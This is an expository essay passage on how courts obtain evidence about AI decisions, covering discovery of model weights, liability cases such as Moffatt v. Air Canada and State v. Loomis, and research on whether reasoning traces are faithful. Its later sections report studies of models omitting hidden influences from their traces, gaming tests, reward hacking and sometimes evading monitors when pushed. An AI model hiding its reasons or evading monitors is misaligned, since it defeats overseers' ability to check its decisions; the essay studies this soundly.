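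Courts have ordered parties to produce a model's weights when the model was simple enough for an expert to read them. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a tool that had cut their care budgets, and they obtained its training data and the weight it gave to each variable. With a formula like that, an expert can calculate how much a particular answer raised or lowered someone's budget. A language model has billions of weights, and none corresponds to a named factor such as income. The expert has to run experiments on them and interpret the results, so the parties would instead dispute whether the interpretation is reliable enough for a court to hear.

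But weights have one advantage over code because an expert can use them to run the model. With the lender's instructions and the original input, she could test any number of altered applications on the version of the model used to refuse the loan. Source code alone may not allow this. When teachers in Houston challenged a program that scored their performance, their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could but still failed to reproduce the scores, because each score depended on data about all the other teachers.

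The reasoning in *Pickett* may apply more strongly to trained models than to DNA software. Many different programs can fit the same description of a method, and Cen and colleagues point out that nearly identical training procedures can produce different systems. A developer's technical report is therefore a poor substitute for the model it describes. A court inclined to follow *Chubbs* could reply that an expert would learn little from the weights that she could not learn from queries, and that handing them over would give away the company's most valuable asset.

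### A demand that claimants cannot meet

*Chubbs* is much closer to the usual result. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the defence fought for the source code, and courts refused to compel disclosure in 21. The legal standard for scientific evidence made little difference to the outcome. The three successful requests were among the more recent, and in each the defence could argue that an independent review of comparable software had found errors that nothing else had revealed.

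These numbers come from criminal cases about one company's program. The 24 judgments are also not independent, since the court in *Pickett* criticised earlier rulings for relying uncritically on the same evidence from the developer. Still, the successful requests suggest how much a claimant may need to show. The defendants could not see TrueAllele's code, so their best argument came from another developer's program, which a court had already opened to inspection. The loan applicant has no similar argument unless an outsider has examined a comparable lending agent and published a flaw.

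Cen and colleagues describe this as a Catch-22. The claimant must justify her request with facts about the system, but the company that holds those facts need not release them until she has done so. They call the result the "privatization of proof". In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him, and his lawyers asked for the data used to test one of its tools for bias. Workday replied that no evaluation data existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The lawyers pointed to a fact sheet in which Workday said it had tested the tool statistically for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer.

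The claimant's disadvantage goes beyond lacking the model. Cen and colleagues list seven things that a company typically has and a claimant lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure to run and analyse such systems. The last three receive less attention in disputes about access, but the others are of no use without them. If the developer sent the applicant's lawyer a copy of the weights, she would still need expensive hardware to load them and a specialist to examine them, and many of the specialists work for AI companies.

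### Exchanging one kind of access for another

A claimant who cannot get the model's weights may be able to use other kinds of access instead. Cen and colleagues argue that most kinds of access can substitute for one another, so that thorough documentation and enough computing power for systematic tests might partly make up for limited access to the model. The claimant could then still gather her evidence while the company protects what it considers most sensitive.

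Goyal and colleagues tested this idea in experiments, though Sarah Cen is an author of both papers, so they are not independent. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things: how far into the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, as a measure of computing power. The value of access depended on the task:

- To measure the gap between a model's average results for two groups, more queries and more computing power helped more than a deeper view of the model.
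- To detect whether a developer had reported the model's response to a different input in place of the real one, access to the internals was decisive.
- To spot lies by four open-weight language models, auditors gained most from their first view of the hidden layers. Seeing further layers did not always help with kinds of lie they had not been trained on.

The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained, so nobody could use the results to calculate how many extra test runs would be worth as much as access to the weights of a lender's agent. The general pattern would still help the applicant's lawyer decide what to ask for. If she wants to know whether applicants with maternity gaps fare worse than others, she should ask for more test runs before she asks for the weights. If she suspects the lender of doctoring its answers to her tests, more answers from the lender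 won't settle the matter, and she has a much stronger argument for inspecting the model itself.

### The three-part test and the refused loan

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use when the two sides cannot agree on access. It builds on existing procedural rules about relevance, proportionality and necessity rather than creating new ones. A judge might use it, for example, if the applicant claimed that the lender's agent marks down people who took maternity leave and the two sides disagreed about access.

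The first step compares what each side has. The test ends there if she could prove her claim with what she already has, or if she could not prove it even with everything the other side has. She has a refusal letter and her own application, which prove very little. The lender has its instructions to the agent, the transcript and thousands of other applications, and the developer has the model. With all of that she could probably find out how the agent treats maternity gaps, so she passes this step. But a request for the weights alone might fail if even the developer could not use them to work out why the model reacts to a gap.

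For the second step, the judge identifies the minimum access she would need to reproduce the elements of her claim, and then compares two ratios. Her request succeeds if

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access.

Risk combines how much the company could lose with how likely that loss is. The applicant would need, at minimum, permission to send pairs of applications, identical except for the maternity gap, through the same version of the agent with the lender's instructions in place. She might also need an anonymised sample of past applications. Cen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a rejected job applicant, and they expect a request for complete source code or model weights to fail because it would add a lot of risk for little extra benefit.

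The formula has two weaknesses. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to recreate the access, since nobody can know in advance how much the evidence will help her. By that measure, the weights of a leading model count as extremely valuable even if no expert can learn anything from them. The ratio also makes it hard to get more than a safe minimum. If the paired tests are worth $100,000 to her and carry an expected risk of $1,000, their ratio is 100. A broader request worth $1 million at a risk of $20,000 has a ratio of 50 and fails, although it would add $900,000 of benefit for $19,000 of extra risk. She would have to argue that the paired tests could not prove her claim, so the judge had set the minimum too low.

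In the third step, the lender can offer a substitute if it serves the applicant's purpose equally well and its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as good. If the developer had retired the model, the lender might propose that a neutral expert analyse the model's past decisions instead. That analysis could show whether applicants with maternity gaps did worse as a group, but not whether this applicant would have received the loan without hers. If the lender considered every form of access too dangerous, it could accept an adverse inference, which allows the court to assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the lender.

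Cen and colleagues' test lets a judge treat several companies as one producing party if they control the evidence between them, which fits a lender and a developer well. This could matter in disputes like the Workday case. By their account, Workday said that job applicants' data belonged to the employers who used its software, and the employers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday, which had the data on its servers. But treating the lender and the developer as one party under the test would not make the developer a defendant, so the applicant's lawyer would still need a subpoena to reach the model.

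## The case for judging the system by its conduct

The applicant's lawyer would need neither the trace nor the weights if the claim didn't depend on why the agent refused the loan. Many legal claims already work this way. A customer who finds glass in a jar of jam doesn't have to show what anyone at the factory was thinking. Supporters of judging AI by its conduct want courts to compare what a system did with what the law requires, and to hold its builders or users responsible for any shortfall. A company could then gain nothing by keeping the system's reasons secret, and a misleading trace wouldn't weaken a claimant's case.

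### Risky agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from a gap in the law. Many rules make liability depend on a mental state, such as knowledge or intent, but current AI systems don't have intentions in the way humans do. A company might therefore escape liability by giving a job to an AI system.

Ayres and Balkin would judge AI programs using two techniques that courts already use. A court can ascribe an intention, for example by treating someone who knew an injury was substantially certain as having intended it. It can also ignore intention and measure conduct against an outside standard, such as the care a reasonable person would take. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would hold the people responsible for it to reasonable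 care, or to a stricter standard if a human doing the same work would face one. For example, a firm that replaced its human financial advisers with AI would still owe its clients the highest standard of care.

They also explain why courts could stop inquiring into mental states for machines but continue to do so for people. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about online threats to show that the speaker understood how threatening the words were. Without that protection, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of breaking the law by mistake. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. This argument is persuasive for speech, but it doesn't address the law's use of intent to grade blame, which is why murder is punished more severely than manslaughter.

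A public figure who sues for defamation must normally prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, Ayres and Balkin would instead treat the model as a possibly defective product. The court would ask whether the model's designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs, testing, and fixing known problems. Ayres and Balkin would also make the fair use defence in copyright depend on similar precautions, so that a court need not examine every output.

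An objective standard still leaves the claimant with a lot to prove. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT generated a false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because he had not shown that the company failed to take reasonable care. A claimant like Walters needs evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and most of it is in the defendant's test reports, complaint files and launch decisions. This approach therefore shifts disputes over access from the model's reasons to the company's documents.

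The approach also needs a person or company to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question and replace. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that position. Unlike the loan applicant, who knows who her lender is, the victim of an anonymously released agent might have no one to sue.

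### A chatbot, a trading program and a risk score

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. A page linked from the answer said the opposite, and the airline refused the refund. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

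Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, but Rivers could decide the case from Moffatt's screenshot and the web page that contradicted the chatbot. He understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." He held the airline responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot.

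But Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without any evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, so the wrong answer was almost enough to prove carelessness. A company with extensive test results would be better able to contest that finding. The chatbot's mistake was also obvious to anyone who compared its answer with the airline's policy. Lenders may refuse people, so a refused loan isn't obviously wrong, and the applicant has to show that the refusal broke a rule.

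In *Quoine v. B2C2*, the judges did have to determine someone's state of mind, and they looked to a programmer's. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. That left the platform with few orders, and its software wrongly classified two customers, who had traded with borrowed money, as unable to cover their debts. It began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price. The matching offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate, when market data ran short. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

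A party can escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that when a program is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input, what matters is what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract. The court asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone acting by mistake would accept it, and whether he had meant to profit. The trial judge had accepted the programmer's evidence that the price was mainly a safeguard. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that a majority of four judges upheld Quoine's liability.

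The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, reasoned that any human who saw the trades would have known something had broken down. The programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought a court should be able to ask whether B2C2 could in good conscience keep the benefit once it discovered the mistake. The majority considered it artificial to imagine what traders would have agreed face to face, since both sides had chosen to let algorithms make their contracts.

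The majority's test worked because a person had chosen the number 10 and could explain why. Nobody chose how the lending agent responds to an employment gap, and making the model deterministic by having it always pick the most probable token would not change that. Mance's approach needs only the transaction and a reasonable observer, so his dissent is more useful than the majority judgment to anyone who wants to judge language models by their conduct.

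Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The sentencing judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated Loomis high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores among other factors. Loomis wanted the reasons for his scores and didn't get them. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret.

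In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that this use of the scores did not violate Loomis's right to due process. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as his number of previous arrests, and could argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. But the court forbade judges to treat the scores as decisive, and it required future reports to carry warnings, including that the method was secret and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

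Cen and colleagues object that a defendant's own inputs and score cannot show whether the result reflects something about him, something about his group, or a mismatch with the population on which the tool was based. The dispute over gender in *Loomis* supports their objection. Loomis claimed that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor. The state replied that the program assessed everyone the same way and then compared men with other men. Because the method was secret, the two sides disagreed about how it worked, and the court approved the use of gender as an aid to accuracy without settling how the method worked.

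### Rules that make up for missing proof

Strict liability goes furthest in removing the need to prove fault, because the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. In December 2023 two US senators introduced a bill that would have applied a similar rule to securities law violations involving AI, with an exception for firms that had taken reasonable steps to prevent them, but it did not become law.

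Under product liability law, the claimant must still prove a defect. A jar of food with glass in it is defective because it differs from what the manufacturer meant to sell, but a language model that gives a harmful answer may be working as built. American claimants would therefore usually have to attack the design, which in many states means weighing its risks against those of a feasible alternative. The reason for the answer may then matter again, because an expert who can't explain the answer will have trouble showing which design change would have prevented it.

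Disparate-impact claims depend on results for whole groups and don't require proof of intent. In American employment cases, the claimant first shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. If a screening program passes 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, the women's pass rate is 70 per cent of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978. To make this comparison, the claimant needs data on many decisions but not the program's code.

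The loan applicant has less reason to rely on a disparate-impact claim. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing such claims from the main federal regulation on lending discrimination.

A judge can also make up for missing evidence with an adverse inference, as Rivers did in Moffatt's case. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so he assumed it was the $380 that Moffatt remembered an employee quoting by phone. Another judge could reason the same way about a missing log. American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e), a judge can tell a jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it. Automatic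 deletion after 30 days would rarely meet that test.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, combines several of these rules and treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An older AI system can come under the new rules if an update or continued learning substantially changes it.

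Suppose an AI-controlled pump gives a patient too much insulin. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, if need be in a form she can understand. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the pump was defective. The court must also presume this if she proves that the pump obviously malfunctioned during normal use or did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

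The directive also helps her if the manufacturer discloses everything but nobody can make sense of it. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the court then presumes it. According to the preamble, she doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics to establish that difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, so it may want to examine the model's internals for its own defence. The manufacturer would then pay for that work, and it already has the model and the specialists.

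None of this would help the loan applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a company's fault and its system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal that October.

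In Europe she would do better with older equality law. Under Directive 2004/113, once a woman establishes facts that suggest sex discrimination in a service, the provider must prove that there was none. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar rule to a Danish employer whose pay system was so opaque that employees could not tell how it set their wages. Once women showed that they earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A lawyer could make much the same argument about a lending model.

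### Claims that turn on a reason

Some claims are harder to recast in terms of results. To prove deliberate discrimination in the United States, a claimant must generally show that the defendant acted because of a protected trait. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a constitutional case from 1979, the Supreme Court held that legislators' knowledge that a law would disadvantage women was not enough. Ayres and Balkin's presumption about foreseeable consequences is hard to reconcile with that ruling. If a court applied the presumption to lending, any lender that could foresee worse results for women might be liable for deliberate discrimination, which would leave little use for the separate category of disparate impact.

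Conduct can reveal more about reasons than critics of this approach allow. If the agent approves an otherwise identical application without the maternity gap, that shows the gap made the difference, without anyone having to read a trace. The lender might reply that the agent counts any interruption in income against an applicant. The applicant's lawyer could then test gaps of the same length for illness or military service. If the agent refused only the application with the maternity gap, the lender's explanation would be hard to maintain.

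Deception is a harder case because fraud ordinarily requires a speaker who knows that a statement is false, or doesn't care whether it is true, and wants the listener to rely on it. Moffatt would have received the same refund whether the chatbot was mistaken or had learned to mislead customers into buying tickets. The difference matters to a regulator, because correcting the chatbot's information would fix a mistake but might not fix a learned tendency to mislead. A single false answer looks the same in both cases, and a rule that only compensates the customer gives nobody much reason to find out which it was.

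Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine. They don't think this requires making the system a legal person. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and developed strategies. A court that accepted the idea would want evidence about the system's goals, so the parties would probably argue again over traces and internals.

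Outcome statistics can miss rare failures. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance. At a million conversations a day, the chatbot would give such advice about 100 times daily. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, and a failure that depends on an unusual phrase might never appear in them. Strict liability can compensate people harmed by such failures, since each needs to prove only one failure. In a negligence case, however, the company would cite the clean test results as proof that it could not have foreseen the danger.

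### Explaining a decision and contesting it

The applicant might gain more from being able to test the agent than from learning why it refused her. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes explaining a decision from giving someone the means to contest it. If a lender tells her that her credit history is too short, it has explained its decision, which may be all the law requires. She still can't verify the data, compare her treatment with other people's, or find out whether a correction would change the result. Stewart argues that most existing rules, including the rights to information in European data protection law, require no more than an explanation.

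He supports the argument with 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. Among the disputes that had ended, claimants who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Claimants with evidence did about equally well whether the organisation had explained itself in detail or not at all. Claimants who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost all four of their cases.

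These figures probably exaggerate the value of access. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers may drop weak cases early and that judges may grant access more readily in strong ones. He coded every case himself, and his tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of cases without access that had ended. He also counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which almost by definition puts people who already had some information in the successful group. By his account, claimants in six cases against online platforms had full access but still lost, because Section 230, an American statute, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

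As a remedy, Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation." Within 30 days of a refusal, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the same version of the system. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer must then justify the difference. The applicant can do this without a lawyer or access to the model's internals.

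A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so fifty queries, which would be plenty for a program that returns the same score every time, may not be enough. If the loan applicant ran each of two versions 25 times, she could reliably detect only a difference in refusal rates of about 40 percentage points or more. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and penalties to deter companies from making their systems behave better during tests, as carmakers have done in emissions tests.

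Loomis could have used such a right to resubmit his answers with his gender changed to female. Both sides already agreed that COMPAS took gender into account, and the test would have shown him how much it affected his score. But a different score would not have shown whether the program treated gender as a risk factor or only compared him with other men, since either could have changed the result. Somebody would have had to examine the calculation to find out.

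## Whether written reasoning shows why a system acted

A trace that discusses only the applicant's income would help the lender, and one that dwells on her employment gap would help her lawyer, but only if the trace is faithful. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether written reasoning is faithful. Their results support the lawyer more than the lender, but neither side can assume that a trace is faithful.

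### The planted-hint test

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly, so they test its written reasoning by introducing a possible reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Among the cases where the hint changed the answer, the researchers count how often the written reasoning acknowledges it.

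Suppose she asks 500 questions with four options each. With the hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions and to some other option on 20. Of the traces for those 100 questions, 30 mention the hint, a rate of 30 per cent. Some of the 100 switches are probably due to chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Besides the model's original answer and the hinted option, each question has two options, which drew an average of 10 switches each, so chance may also account for about 10 of the switches to the hinted option. If all 30 mentions are in the traces for the other 90, the rate is 33 per cent.

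Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models existed, by showing that cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied six kinds of hint to two reasoning models. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and traces from DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length and apparent care are not evidence that a trace is complete.

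Young repeated the test with the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. The rates at which the models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent to 89.9 per cent, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and two lawyers reading the same trace could also disagree about whether it contains an acknowledgment.

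A simple keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but in 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment in their answers, but the figures alone don't establish that, since an answer is usually much shorter than a trace. They suggest, however, that someone who receives only the answer will miss many of the influences that the trace would reveal.

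### Omissions in ordinary decisions

Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using them. It tested 15 models on pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first version in 198 of 200 runs and no to the reversed version in 126 of 200. In one pair of answers, each argument looks plausible on its own, but the two are inconsistent, because the model compared hemispheres for the first version and argued for the reversed version that "south of" had no useful meaning between continents.

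Across 4,834 pairs, the share that met the study's criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. In Chen's experiments, the same Claude model's traces omitted the hint three times out of four. The results are compatible because Chen counted only answers that a hint had changed, while the later study counted every pair, including those where the model had no hidden tendency to report. A low rate on the reversed questions may therefore mean only that a model has few such tendencies. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question might have led a model to recall different facts, in which case some of the contradictions would be mistakes rather than unfaithfulness.

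*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the applicant's case. Seven models received 2,500 synthetic loan applications in paired versions that differed in a single attribute. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning for the refusal, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but in its reasoning for the approval, it concluded that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either case. Overall, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the decisions that reversed.

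A judge who read either of those traces alone would find a plausible financial reason that fitted the application. But an effect of 3.7 points means that religion made no difference to most applicants. The study is a good reason to doubt that a trace mentions every factor that affected the decision, but not a reason to presume that a typical refusal has a hidden motive.

How often a trace leaves something out also depends on the kind of decision. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, added irrelevant details to ordinary requests, such as a remark that an airline had drawn criticism for its labour practices. For the cases in which the detail changed the model's choice, they had GPT-5 read the traces and told it exactly which detail to look for. GPT-5 found the detail's influence in 16 per cent of these cases when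 seven reasoning models chose between two everyday options, and in 93 per cent when the same models chose software for a coding task. For three of the models, all from Anthropic, GPT-5 could read only summaries of the traces, so the summariser may have caused some of the omissions.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland then added an instruction that a careful company might use, telling the models to rely on practical factors such as price and timing. The irrelevant details changed the everyday choices almost as often as before, but GPT-5 now found their influence in only 5 per cent of the changes. If a lender told its agent to ignore employment gaps, the gaps might likewise disappear from the traces but still affect the decisions.

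Whether a trace discloses what influenced an answer also depends on how the information reached the agent. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, this rate was lower when the clue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. The lender's agent retrieves the credit file through a tool, so the lawyer should expect its traces to be least informative about details buried in that file.

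### Reasoning that a model has to write down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the trace as a scratchpad, whereas the experiments so far treat it as a model's account of itself. Someone doing long division writes down the intermediate figures because she needs them for the next step, whether or not she wants to explain herself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, accepts that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value, but its experiments suggest that traces may still contain enough information to monitor models in practice.

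*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about forty researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes, explains why a language model may be in the same position. Within one round of computation, information moves only upwards through the model's layers. To do further work on a result from the last layer, the model has to write a token, which the first layer reads in the next round. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. A calculation of 200 steps, each depending on the one before, would then need at least four rounds, and the intermediate results could pass between rounds only through the text. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) makes the theoretical argument that a model writing nothing down cannot solve problems that need ever more sequential steps as the input grows, because the depth of computation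 per token is fixed.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy task from habit, in which case the decisive factor need not appear in the text. They also concede that even when a hard task makes written reasoning necessary, the text might contain only the harmless part of that reasoning.

Several experiments support the argument. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind planted an influence that a model could use only by doing multi-step arithmetic. According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland, the trace then never failed to acknowledge the influence. The same year, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors were better at catching reward hacking when they read traces than when they saw only actions.

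Duzan and Cooper Stickland got a weaker version of Emmons's result. They replaced the plain remark about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt: one company operated the airline, another handled its ground services, and a regulator had fined the second for withholding overtime pay. A model had to link these facts before they could affect its choice. GPT-5 found the influence in 51 per cent of the changed choices, compared with 12 per cent when the same details were stated plainly. Six links were enough to make written reasoning necessary for most models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 it took fifteen. If stronger models can do more between one token and the next, fewer influences will have to appear in the text.

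Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They asked a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to diagnose thyroid disease from 22 details about each patient. They selected cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so the reasoning could not be a justification for an answer it had already reached. They then ran each case many times with and without one detail, such as the patient's sex.

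If the model is right in 50 per cent of runs with the detail and 40 per cent without it, then at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20 per cent, of the correct answers given with the detail depended on it. In the experiment, this minimum averaged 19 per cent for the patient's sex and 24 per cent for a detail about the drug thyroxine. Bürger and colleagues also inserted each detail only at the point where the written reasoning had settled on an answer. Sex then had roughly 7 per cent of its full effect and the thyroxine detail roughly 14 per cent. Most of the influence must therefore have come from changing the course of the reasoning, even though the traces almost never used either detail as a reason.

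They explain the difference from Emmons's results by suggesting that a factor may need little reasoning of its own even when the task needs a lot. They suggest that traces become reliable when a model must devote many consecutive steps to the factor in question. This is still a hypothesis, and they tested no model larger than 31 billion parameters. If it is right, traces would be much better evidence of plans than of prejudices. An agent that has to work out how to get past a company's access controls would probably have to write down much of the plan, whereas a lending model would not have to work anything out to mark an applicant down for a gap. Ordinary judgments may not need written reasoning at all. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems, though it tested models that are now old.

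### OpenAI's measurements and GPT-6 Astra

To catch misconduct, a company doesn't need a complete account of each decision, only a trace that contains enough for a monitor, human or automated, to predict some specified fact about what the model did. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI call this property monitorability, and they published a set of tests for it in December 2025. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three forms of these tests. The monitor looks for signs that a change to the input affected the model's behaviour, for evidence of a valid route to a correct answer, or for misconduct such as cheating on an impossible coding task. Guan and colleagues compared monitors that read only the trace, only the actions, or everything.

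Their main score can be understood as the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that caught 85 per cent and cleared 88 per cent would score about 0.75. Duzan and Cooper Stickland report that leading models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across OpenAI's tests. On their own tests, the score was 0.81 for the coding task but only 0.16 for the everyday choices, so a court could learn little about loan decisions from a good average score.

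The scores can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's more detailed model card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths, so shorter traces are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes misbehave without OpenAI's monitors noticing.

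Because of the decrease, a clean trace from Astra is weaker evidence for a defendant than one from Sol. The decrease doesn't mean that Astra misbehaves more, since OpenAI says it is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A lender that relies on a clean trace should have to show how often that version of the model, not an earlier one, leaves out the kind of factor in dispute.

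### Traces that people cannot read

The argument from necessity depends on a model doing its long reasoning in text, and some newer designs weaken that assumption. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. In this looped design, the model sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 60-layer model in the earlier example went through its layers four times, it could complete all 200 steps without writing anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information, which broke the story, of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of the design.

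A new model design does not always make written reasoning less useful. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemma built as a diffusion model, which refines a block of text over several passes instead of writing one token after another. This version was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary one, even though its reasoning traces were shorter and shorter traces are generally harder to monitor.

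A trace can also become unintelligible to people even if it is still text. Companies train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct results, which does little to keep their reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained this way drifted away from legible English. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having another language model score how legible a trace is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. In court, someone would have to translate an illegible trace. If another AI system did so, the other side could fairly ask how anyone had checked the translation, since no human might be able to read the original.

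### How much silence and admission prove

As a rule of thumb, then, a trace that omits a motive is weak evidence that the motive was absent, while a trace that states one is stronger evidence that it was present. The rule depends on how often the model mentions factors that influenced it and how often it mentions factors that did not.

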